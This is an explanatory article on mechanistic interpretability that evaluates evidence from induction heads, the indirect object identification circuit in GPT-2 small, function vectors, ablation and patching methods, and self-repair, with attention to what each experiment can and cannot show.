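# Arithmetic circuits, copying circuits and function vectors as evidence of progress in mechanistic interpretability

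## How researchers test a claim about a transformer's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers cite three kinds of result as signs that this new field is advancing: circuits that copy text, circuits that do arithmetic, and function vectors, which are vectors inside a language model that determine which task the model performs.

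In a 2024 exchange with Jacob Hilton, Dmitry Vaintrob defended arithmetic circuits, copying circuits and function vectors as progress in mechanistic interpretability. Judging his defence requires some knowledge of what a language model is made of and what experiments on its internals can establish. Nearly all the evidence comes from transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### What a transformer computes

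A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. For a single position, layer $l$ does this:

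$$h_l = h_{l-1} + m_l + \sum_k a_l^k$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_l^k$ is the output of head $k$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP layer. The heads all read $h_{l-1}$ in parallel. The MLP layer then reads the stream after the heads' outputs have been added to it.

Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the original token vector plus what each head and MLP layer wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what one layer writes until another layer removes it. They also point out that its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is why much of the research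 looks for directions in the stream and pays little attention to single coordinates.

A head's work splits into two parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") decides which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit ("output" and "value") decides what it writes once it attends. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly adapted, the head's output at position $i$ is

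$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{h_i W_{QK} h_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the head. The matrix $W_{QK}$ scores how well position $i$ matches each earlier position $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$ converts the vector at each attended position into something to write. One can study the two matrices separately, which makes heads much easier to analyse than they first look. A head that copies, for instance, needs an OV circuit that raises the chance of whatever token it attends to, whichever way its QK circuit picks that token.

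The MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activity.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token $t$ is $e^{z_t}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over all tokens $v$, where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Because the final vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, each logit is too, and researchers can calculate how much each component contributed directly. Transformers also rescale their vectors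 at several points, but for a fixed input this acts roughly like multiplication by a constant, so most analyses fold it into the neighbouring matrices. The token's starting vector also contributes to the logits, but it contains nothing about the rest of the text, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow that token, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

Direct contributions miss a lot, though, because a head in an early layer may affect the output only by changing what later layers compute. Its direct effect on the logits is then close to zero, and researchers have to intervene in the model to detect its influence.

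### Ablation, patching and probing on one prompt

In a toy example, the clean prompt is "The capital of France is", for which the model predicts "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Italy is", for which it predicts "Rome". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

The score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", called the logit difference. Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. The difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a value of 4 means that "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome". A component that raises both logits equally, such as one that favours city names in general, doesn't change the score. The score is therefore useful for studying how the model picks the right city, but not how it knows to name a city at all.

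Suppose someone claims that a particular attention head carries the identity of the country from the word "France" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

Ablation, the simplest test, removes an attention head's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. In zero ablation, researchers rerun the clean prompt with the head's output set to zero. If the logit difference drops from 4 to 0.5, the head matters, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Part of the head's output may be much the same on every prompt, and later layers have adapted to its presence during training. Zeroing the output removes that part too, which gives the later layers a kind of input they never received in training. Some of the drop may therefore come from this disruption rather than from the loss of information specific to the prompt.

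Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the part common to those prompts and removes the part specific to the current one. Suppose the logit difference now falls only to 2. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over questions about capitals preserves whatever the head contributes to "the answer is a capital city" and removes only its information about the specific country.

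Activation patching goes a step further and puts something specific in the gap:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the head's output at the last position.
2. Run the clean prompt, but swap in the stored output at that point and let everything downstream compute as usual.
3. Read the logit difference again.

Suppose the result is 0. The head now supplies Italy instead of France, and the model assigns the two cities equal probability.

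Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat all of these tests as one measurement from the statistics of cause and effect. A mediator is anything that lies between an input and an output and passes on the input's influence. Its indirect effect is

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where $m$ is the score, $z_1$ is the value that the mediator $z$ takes naturally on input $x$, and $z_2$ is the value that the experimenter forces on it. The toy head has three different indirect effects on the same prompt:

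| Replacement for the head's output | Logit difference afterwards | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Average over many prompts | 2 | 2 |
| Output from the Italy prompt | 0 | 4 |

None of the three is the true effect, because a head's measured effect depends on the value that replaces its output. A paper that reports the effect without the replacement value gives an incomplete measurement.

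Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying the head's clean output into the corrupted run. This raises the logit difference from −4 to 0, which closes 4 of the 8 points between the two prompts, a recovery of 50%. Recovery is a common way to report results, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, warns that the ratio can be far above 100% or below zero when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, because the denominator is then nearly zero.

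The result shows that the head's output differs between the two prompts and that something downstream uses the difference. Observing the head could not have established this causal fact. But patching cannot detect anything the prompts share. A component that encodes "name the capital" behaves identically on both, so swapping its output changes nothing, and the experiment misses it. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. A large effect also does not explain how the head finds the country, or what form the information takes when it arrives. Path patching is slightly more specific, because it changes only the signal from one component to another, while every other component still receives the original signal.

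A null result is even weaker evidence. If two heads carry information about the country and either one is enough, removing one changes little, so both can look unimportant when tested one at a time. Barez and colleagues name redundant pathways as one reason strict proofs of necessity are so hard to get.

Much older work instead used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. One could probably train a probe to predict "Europe" from the vector at the word "France", but its success would give no reason to think that the model uses the continent to answer the question. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the property, or, if it is powerful enough, it may be doing the computation itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*,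 recall that many badly controlled probes seemed to find more information in random vectors than in trained ones.

One way to check a probe's result is to train the same probe on random labels and count only its advantage over that baseline. A better check, called amnesic probing, is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, the model was using something along that direction, though the deletion may have removed other information too. If they don't, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are best for generating hypotheses, which interventions then have to test, and that seems right.

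### Circuits and looser explanations

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. For the toy prompt, it might consist of some MLP layers that process "France", the head that moves the country, and a later head that turns the country into "Paris". A circuit can describe a single prompt or a whole task. For a whole task, researchers average their measurements over a dataset of similar prompts.

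The standard test of a whole circuit is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour. To run it alone, researchers keep the circuit's components as they are and replace everything else with zeros, averages or values from corrupted prompts. If the logit difference is then 3.2, compared with 4 in the full model, the circuit recovers 80% of it. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. Some researchers call a circuit faithful only if it passes both tests.

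A circuit can score highly just by including too much of the model, since the entire model is perfectly faithful to itself. The score therefore has to be judged alongside the circuit's size and compared with the scores of random sets of components of the same size, a comparison Barez and colleagues recommend. They write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They give no citation for that range, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a finding. Even a score of 100% would apply only to the prompts tested. For example, a circuit for the capitals of European countries might not work for the capitals of American states.

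Showing that a circuit is faithful also doesn't establish what its parts do. Researchers can find five heads that suffice for a behaviour without knowing why. The cases below involve two kinds of explanation. In a low-level circuit, the components are identified and we know what each one computes. For example, we know what a head's QK circuit matches on to make it attend to the country, and what its OV circuit writes. A high-level mechanism is a representation with a known effect, though how the model constructs it may be unknown.

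Function vectors are of the high-level kind, and they come from the study of in-context learning. In-context learning, also called few-shot learning, means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Egypt: Cairo, Italy:", a model continues with "Rome" without being told the task. The term is also used for an older, looser measure of how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measures whether a longer context helps at all, which it could do without the model learning any task.

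Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from that prompt and adds it to the residual stream on a different prompt, and the model starts naming capitals. This is good causal evidence that the vector can trigger the task. It doesn't show how the model built the vector from two examples, or which later components turn it into "Rome". The model may also represent the task in other ways. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but refusal may have other representations that nobody has identified.

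### From vision models to transformers

The circuits programme began with vision networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one called InceptionV1 and made three claims, which they labelled speculative: networks consist of features, meaning directions that correspond to something understandable; weights connect these features into circuits; and similar features and circuits appear across different models and tasks. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and acknowledged that Schwann's third had turned out badly wrong.

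Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different orientation. They offered seven lines of evidence. The images they optimised to activate the neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that activated the neurons most. As they rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started. They could also read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights. When they used their understanding of that procedure to set all the weights by hand, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This test is much harder to pass than ablation, because it requires knowing what the weights do. They still reported many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. They also found neurons that they couldn't explain this way, including one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

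In 2021 Chris Olah, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models with a different group of co-authors, including Elhage. They compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They started with transformers that had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, while GPT-3 had 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. They had made much less progress in understanding MLP layers, and they called this a major weakness of the work.

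According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier and were then losing credibility. The term has since taken on several meanings. In its narrow technical sense, it covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. In its broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals, including work with probes. It also has two social senses. One refers to work by people from a single community, which grew up largely around concern over AI risk, and the other, looser sense refers to all interpretability research.

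How new mechanistic interpretability is depends on how one defines it. Linguistically minded researchers were already probing language models and intervening on their neurons before 2020, and some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. For example, a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first mechanistic study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, because its authors inspected every weight of their small network to see what rule it had learned. An argument that relies on the field being young must therefore refer to the narrower programme of reverse-engineering circuits, which was about four years old when Vaintrob made his case.

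Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, under which an explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most of the early work. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, would count as only one component of an explanation. Researchers would also have to show how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict "B" next.

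## How induction heads copy repeated text

Suppose an article about birds mentions the waxwing, and the model's tokenizer splits that word into "w", "ax" and "wing". Later in the article, "w" appears again. Few English words begin with "wax", so "w" alone is weak evidence that "ax" comes next. A model with an induction head predicts "ax" anyway, because "ax" followed "w" the last time. It then predicts "wing", because "wing" followed "ax".

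Elhage and colleagues found the circuit that copies repeated text in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and used the model's weights to work out how the circuit operates. A few months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) claimed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The evidence for the circuit is much stronger than the evidence for this broader claim.

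### Two heads and one repeated word

The circuit needs two heads, one in each layer:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position just before. At the first "ax" it reads "w", and it adds a vector there that amounts to "preceded by w".
2. At the second "w", the induction head in the second layer compares the current token with these marks. The mark at "ax" matches, so the head attends to "ax".
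3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, which is "ax".

The algebra is short. Let $e_w$ and $e_{ax}$ be the token vectors and $P$ the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Ignoring the other heads, the residual stream at the first "ax" is $e_{ax} + e_w P$ after the first layer. The induction head's attention score from the second "w" to that position then includes

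$$e_w W_{QK}\,(e_{ax} + e_w P)^{\top} = e_w W_{QK}\, e_{ax}^{\top} + e_w \left(W_{QK} P^{\top}\right) e_w^{\top}$$

The term with $P$ compares the current token with the token before "ax". If the matrix $W_{QK}P^{\top}$ gives identical tokens a high score and different tokens a low one, the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time. This mechanism doesn't depend on the tokens being "w" and "ax", so the circuit also works on pairs that never occurred together in training. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing.

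An attention score compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. Here the previous-token head changes the key, so Elhage and colleagues call the connection K-composition. In Q-composition an earlier head changes the query, and in V-composition it changes the content that the later head copies. One can measure any of these connections from the weights by multiplying the two heads' matrices and dividing the size of the product by the size of each original matrix. The ratio is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to.

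A single attention layer can't do this. Before any head has run, the vector at "ax" contains nothing about the token before it, so a head's score for that position is the same whether "w" or "b" came before it. A one-layer model can at most learn a table of what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, such as "if 'ax' appeared earlier and the current token is 'w', raise the logit of 'ax'". It has to learn these associations from its training data. The table also has built-in errors, because the QK and OV circuits each depend on only two of the three tokens. For example, a head that promotes "mind" after "keep ... in" and "bay" after "keep ... at" must also promote "bay" after "keep ... in".

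### Reading copying from the weights

To see what a head writes, one can multiply its OV matrix by the token table $W_E$ on one side and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ on the other:

$$M = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is how much attending to token $s$ raises the logit of token $t$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens $v$ for which $vM = \lambda v$, so a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ means that attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture. A head that copied every token perfectly would have only positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about equal numbers of positive and negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were mainly copying.

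Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal of $M$, so they guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, and yet its second token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist, and report that other measures of copying, along with their own inspection of the matrices, pointed the same way.

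They ran the same test on the matching matrix $W_{QK}P^{\top}$. In the two-layer model, every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, because a strong connection doesn't have to have positive eigenvalues. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although the sequence lacked the ordinary statistics of language.

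The original published diagram showed the induction heads reading from only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, but a bug in the group's matrix library had hidden some connections. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head is still as important, but the circuit in that model is less simple than it first looked.

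Induction heads can also work in a second way. GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some of its induction heads use these positions for "pointer arithmetic". An earlier head at the second "w" attends to the first "w" and copies its position, say 17. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to position 18, where it finds "ax". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changed the induction head's query. Anthropic's own models couldn't use this method because they don't store positions in the residual stream. Seeing a head copy repeated text therefore isn't enough to tell which of the two mechanisms it uses.

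### A sudden change during training

Weights are much harder to trace in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on random tokens. For the prefix-matching score, they repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times and measured the fraction of a head's attention that went to the tokens an induction head should attend to. The copying score is the share of the head's total boost to the logits that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measures.

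They applied these scores to 34 transformers at many points in training. Most were small, with one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. Six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning in the older, looser sense, as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

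In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference (loss at position 50 minus loss at position 500) jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed roughly constant. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their loss showed neither of these changes.

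The model's predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads had caused the jump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

But the jump and the formation of induction heads, which happen at the same time, may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this could be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The training schedule is another possible cause. They write that no scheduled change coincides with the jump, but their technical details put the jump between 1 and 3 billion tokens in the small models, whose learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. The schedule is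 unlikely to be the full explanation, since one-layer models trained the same way had no jump.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could support an induction head. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where the model learns a value of $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at "ax" can now contain information about "w" without any help from an earlier head. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now have one, and they did. In two-layer models the jump came earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the ability to match on the previous token is what small models need for the jump. It is weaker evidence about large models, which have room for other mechanisms, and the group tested the change only in models with one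 or two layers.

### Ablations in small models, correlations in large ones

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on the token-loss difference. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations across models and stages of training. In small attention-only models, almost all of this difference appeared to come from induction heads.

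In each case they first recorded every head's attention pattern, then ran the model again with those patterns frozen and one head's output set to zero. This avoids much of the usual trouble with zero ablation. With frozen patterns and no MLP layers, the logits are a sum of terms, apart from a rescaling, and zeroing a head subtracts exactly the terms that involve it. But the method misses how a previous-token head contributes to this circuit. That head changes where the induction head attends, and freezing the patterns preserves this effect even when the previous-token head's output is zero. The ablations therefore measure what induction heads write, but little of the rest of the circuit.

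Oddly, removing most other heads increased the token-loss difference, apparently because those heads helped with ordinary prediction and their absence left more for induction heads to contribute. Olsson and colleagues list two other results as unexplained. In one six-layer model, removing a head that was not an induction head had much the same effect as reversing the change in training. In another, removing one induction head moved the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

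For small models with MLP layers, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as causal but only of medium strength. An MLP layer can depend on several heads at once, so the effect of removing one head no longer equals its contribution.

They ran no ablations on the six larger models, where ablations would have been expensive. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each larger model, compared with 200 of each small one. Each snapshot came after about twice as many training steps as the last, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains only one or two. When measurements are this far apart, the fact that two changes coincide is weaker evidence of a link between them.

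What they could offer for large models was examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model they found heads that pass the induction test on random tokens and also do something more abstract:

- One head attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. It has a high prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20.
- Another handles lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Attending at random would give about a quarter.

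These heads may run the same matching operation on vectors in which earlier layers have already represented "temple" and "Tempel" similarly. Olsson and colleagues propose this explanation, but they could not trace the mechanism and call the examples anecdotal. Nobody removed the translation head to see whether the model's translations got worse.

The token-loss difference is about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. It is therefore very unlikely to measure whatever makes large models better at learning a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues were open about choosing this broad measure over few-shot learning.

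### Why the loss drops all at once

Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads form suddenly but did not explain why. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a setting they could control almost completely. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of five items: an image of a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give the repeated character's label. Because the labels were assigned at random in every sequence, memorising which label went with which character did not help.

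At first the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its loss stayed flat, then fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also did well on new characters and on pairs of labels it had not seen together.

Their explanation starts from a toy model. Suppose a task needs three parts, and the output is the product of their strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$. With single numbers in place of the vectors that Singh and colleagues used, and a target of 1, the loss and the rate at which gradient descent increases $a$ are

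$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three parts start at 0.1, then $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ already equal 1, it grows at 0.9, about ninety times as fast. Improving one part barely reduces the loss while the others are weak, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then falls quickly once all three have grown. If the other two parts work from the start, the loss falls exponentially with no flat stretch.

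In a real network, Singh and colleagues forced some steps of the circuit to work perfectly from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and let the network learn the rest. They left only one second-layer head active to keep the experiment simple.

| Steps that worked from the start | Loss during training |
|---|---|
| None | Flat, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attending to the previous token | Much the same |
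| Everything in the first layer | A sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Briefly flat, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| The first layer and matching | A smooth exponential |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop: the first-layer head that passes information forward, the matching step in the induction head, and the copying step. Copying strongly affected when induction heads formed, although earlier work had concentrated on matching and mostly treated copying as easy. With more possible labels, the model took longer to learn to copy, and induction heads formed later. With more character classes, matching became the slow step instead.

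In each experiment, Singh and colleagues changed the learning process and observed the result, which is stronger evidence than two curves jumping together. But they studied one small network on an artificial task that rewards little besides induction. They say only that the interaction may explain the drop, and they did not test whether the same three parts set the timing in a model trained on ordinary text.

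Singh and colleagues also found a lot of redundancy. All eight heads in the full network's second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, to around 98%, and removing any other had almost no effect. When they switched off all but one head in the layer, several of the weaker heads performed well alone. The strongest head alone reached about 98%, the same as the other seven together. The connections between heads were also redundant, with three previous-token heads feeding the induction heads and no one-to-one pairing. When only one second-layer head was available throughout training, the model still learned the task, but more slowly.

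Olsson and colleagues also removed one head at a time, so their ablations may have missed redundancy of this kind.

### What other researchers reproduced

The basic circuit has held up well. Olsson and colleagues published two outside replications with their paper. In one, Adam Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, then tested how exact the description of the circuit was. They replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with perfect attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would have caused. Replacing the induction head's pattern with attention to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. These rules therefore leave roughly a quarter of the contribution of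 the induction head's attention unexplained, even in a very small model.

Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural test to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. His result shows the behaviour in larger models, but it doesn't show that the explanation of the weights also holds there. By February 2023, a number of researchers had reproduced the general results, according to Chris Olah. Singh and colleagues also saw the sudden onset in the network they trained on a very different task.

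The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning has held up less well. Olsson and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis with preliminary and indirect evidence, which was correlational for large models. Later researchers challenged it by comparing induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors, and others found "concept induction heads", which copy a word's meaning rather than its next token.

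## How GPT-2 small chooses which name to copy

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The induction circuit doesn't help here, because at the last word an induction head would find the earlier "to" and promote "the", as in "to the store". The model has to copy the right one of the two names.

Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to perform it. This OpenAI model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads.

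On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. But the correct name's average probability was 49%, since other words could also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counted an answer as correct only when the correct name was the most likely of all tokens. The circuit mainly explains how the model chooses between the two names.

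### Working backwards with path patching

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked back. They wanted to know which heads write the answer directly, but ordinary activation patching mixes a head's direct effect with everything it changes in later heads. They introduced path patching to separate the two. For each sentence they made a counterpart with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no single right answer. To test the path from one head (the sender) to some later point (the receiver), they did the following:

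1. Run both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its stored output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record what would arrive at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and read the logit difference.

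The receiver can be the final vector, as it was in the first round, or the query, key or value of a later head. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 reduced the logit difference sharply (head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero). Patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so those two heads normally make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues then used the heads they had found as the new receivers and repeated the search until they reached the start of the sentence.

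### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The table lists the resulting classes roughly in the order in which they act.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", write that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and write the position of the first "John" |
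| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over if the name movers stop working |

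The name movers are the easiest part to check. On average they put 59% of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vector at each name through a head's OV matrix and computed the resulting logits. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

A name mover would copy "John" just as readily, so something has to direct its attention to "Mary". This is the job of the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject", here John), which change the name movers' queries. They could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To find out, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the names or their positions had changed. The results roughly fit

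$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's position. The value of $t$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. Adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference, so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two "John"s and not an absolute position.

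Induction heads therefore do a different job here from the one Olsson and colleagues described. The heads' output works as a pointer to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. For lack of time, they also left out the detailed checks of the weights that Elhage and colleagues had made in a two-layer model. Every test of the circuit leaves the MLP layers intact. Removing all the MLP layers after the first makes the model unable to do the task, so the 26 attention heads are only part of an explanation.

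### Backup heads and self-repair

To make sure they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in the same and later layers had begun to copy "Mary" in their place.

Someone who had run only this ablation would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching to the output holds the other heads fixed, so it measures what a head contributes in the intact model. Ablation lets later heads respond, so it measures the lost contribution minus whatever the rest of the model makes up. Backup heads are harder to account for than two heads that always do the same job, because some of them do little for the task until an ablation damages the model. It isn't obvious whether such heads belong in an account of the undamaged model.

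The class is also loosely defined. Wang and colleagues kept eight heads whose effect exceeded an arbitrary 2% threshold after the ablation. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

Wang and colleagues guessed that this self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair across model families and sizes, so the effect isn't limited to one artificial task. The repair was usually partial, sometimes overshot, and varied too much from prompt to prompt for researchers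 to correct an ablation result by a fixed factor. Part of it comes from the rescaling of the final vector, because removing a head changes the size of that vector and therefore the weight of every other contribution.

### What head 10.7 does on ordinary text

The negative name movers are a strange part of the circuit because they lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role.

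Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted this description.

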